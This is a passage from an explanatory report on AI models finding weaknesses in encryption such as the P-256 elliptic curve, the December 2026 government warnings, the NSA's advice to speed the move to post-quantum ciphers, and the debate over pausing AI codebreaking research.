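operations, where *C* is a constant that they do not give. With *b* at 256 and logarithms to base 2, the exponent is about 152 × *C*. If *C* is 1, the new method takes 2^152 operations and is slower than the old one, which takes 2^128. If *C* is 0.5, it takes only 2^76, and P-256 is in serious trouble. Nobody has publicly recovered a key this way.

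*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) applies the technique to structured lattices, where the new method would overtake existing attacks only at astronomical sizes. The paper lists ChatGPT as its author, "with a lot of prompting" from the cryptographer Nigel Smart.

### The December warnings

On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some ciphers in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). But the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects American secrets, told operators of classified systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum ciphers. The next day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice papers (Martin, 2026,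 *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The Centre does not expect criminals to be able to use it.

Geller (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that some experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that each had found weaknesses in encryption while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are mathematical, so a software update can remove them only by changing the cipher. Both companies now plan to switch their own systems to other ciphers by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

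Neither the companies nor the governments have named the ciphers. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than expected, because the NSA's list of ciphers to look for includes them but leaves out RSA and the larger curve P-384. Hurst is less sure, because the NSA had preferred RSA and P-384 in earlier guidance. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) adds that a reliable source told him P-256 was broken. He stresses that cryptographers call a cipher broken when it is weaker than it should be, even if nobody can read a message.

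Valsorda is probably right about P-256, but mainly because of Schneier's source, since Hurst's objection to the list is a good one. A general weakness in elliptic curves could still leave P-384 usable for a while. If an attack cut the exponent by a third (an invented figure), breaking P-256 would take about 2^85 operations, down from 2^128, and a very rich attacker might manage that. Breaking P-384 would still take 2^128 operations, down from 2^192.

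Even an attack that is years away matters now, because spies can record encrypted messages and decrypt them once the attack becomes possible. Switching to a new cipher does not protect messages they have already recorded. Britain wants its most important systems to switch by the end of 2030. If a message sent just before then has to stay secret for ten years, the old cipher must hold until the end of 2040.

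The NSA's advice surprised Schneier because the post-quantum replacements are newer ciphers that experts have studied far less, which could make them easier for AI to break. One precaution is to combine an old cipher with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. CIRG recommends combining ciphers based on different kinds of mathematics, so that a single discovery is less likely to break both.

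### Should AI codebreaking stop?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI research on breaking ciphers at the NSA's request, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News. The agency is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let it see important findings first. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop attacks on widely used ciphers.

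A pause keeps attacks away from people who could not find them alone, and it gives organisations time to switch. But Schneier expects it to help for only a few months, until open models catch up. Soghoian told Reuters that "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", and thinks a pause will fail because foreign companies will do the same research.

The pause also hurts defenders. Users of the new ciphers need to know whether attempts to break them with the best models have failed, and a company that has stopped making such attempts cannot tell them. If the NSA sees significant findings first, it will have to choose between warning the public about a weakness and keeping it secret for its own codebreakers to use.
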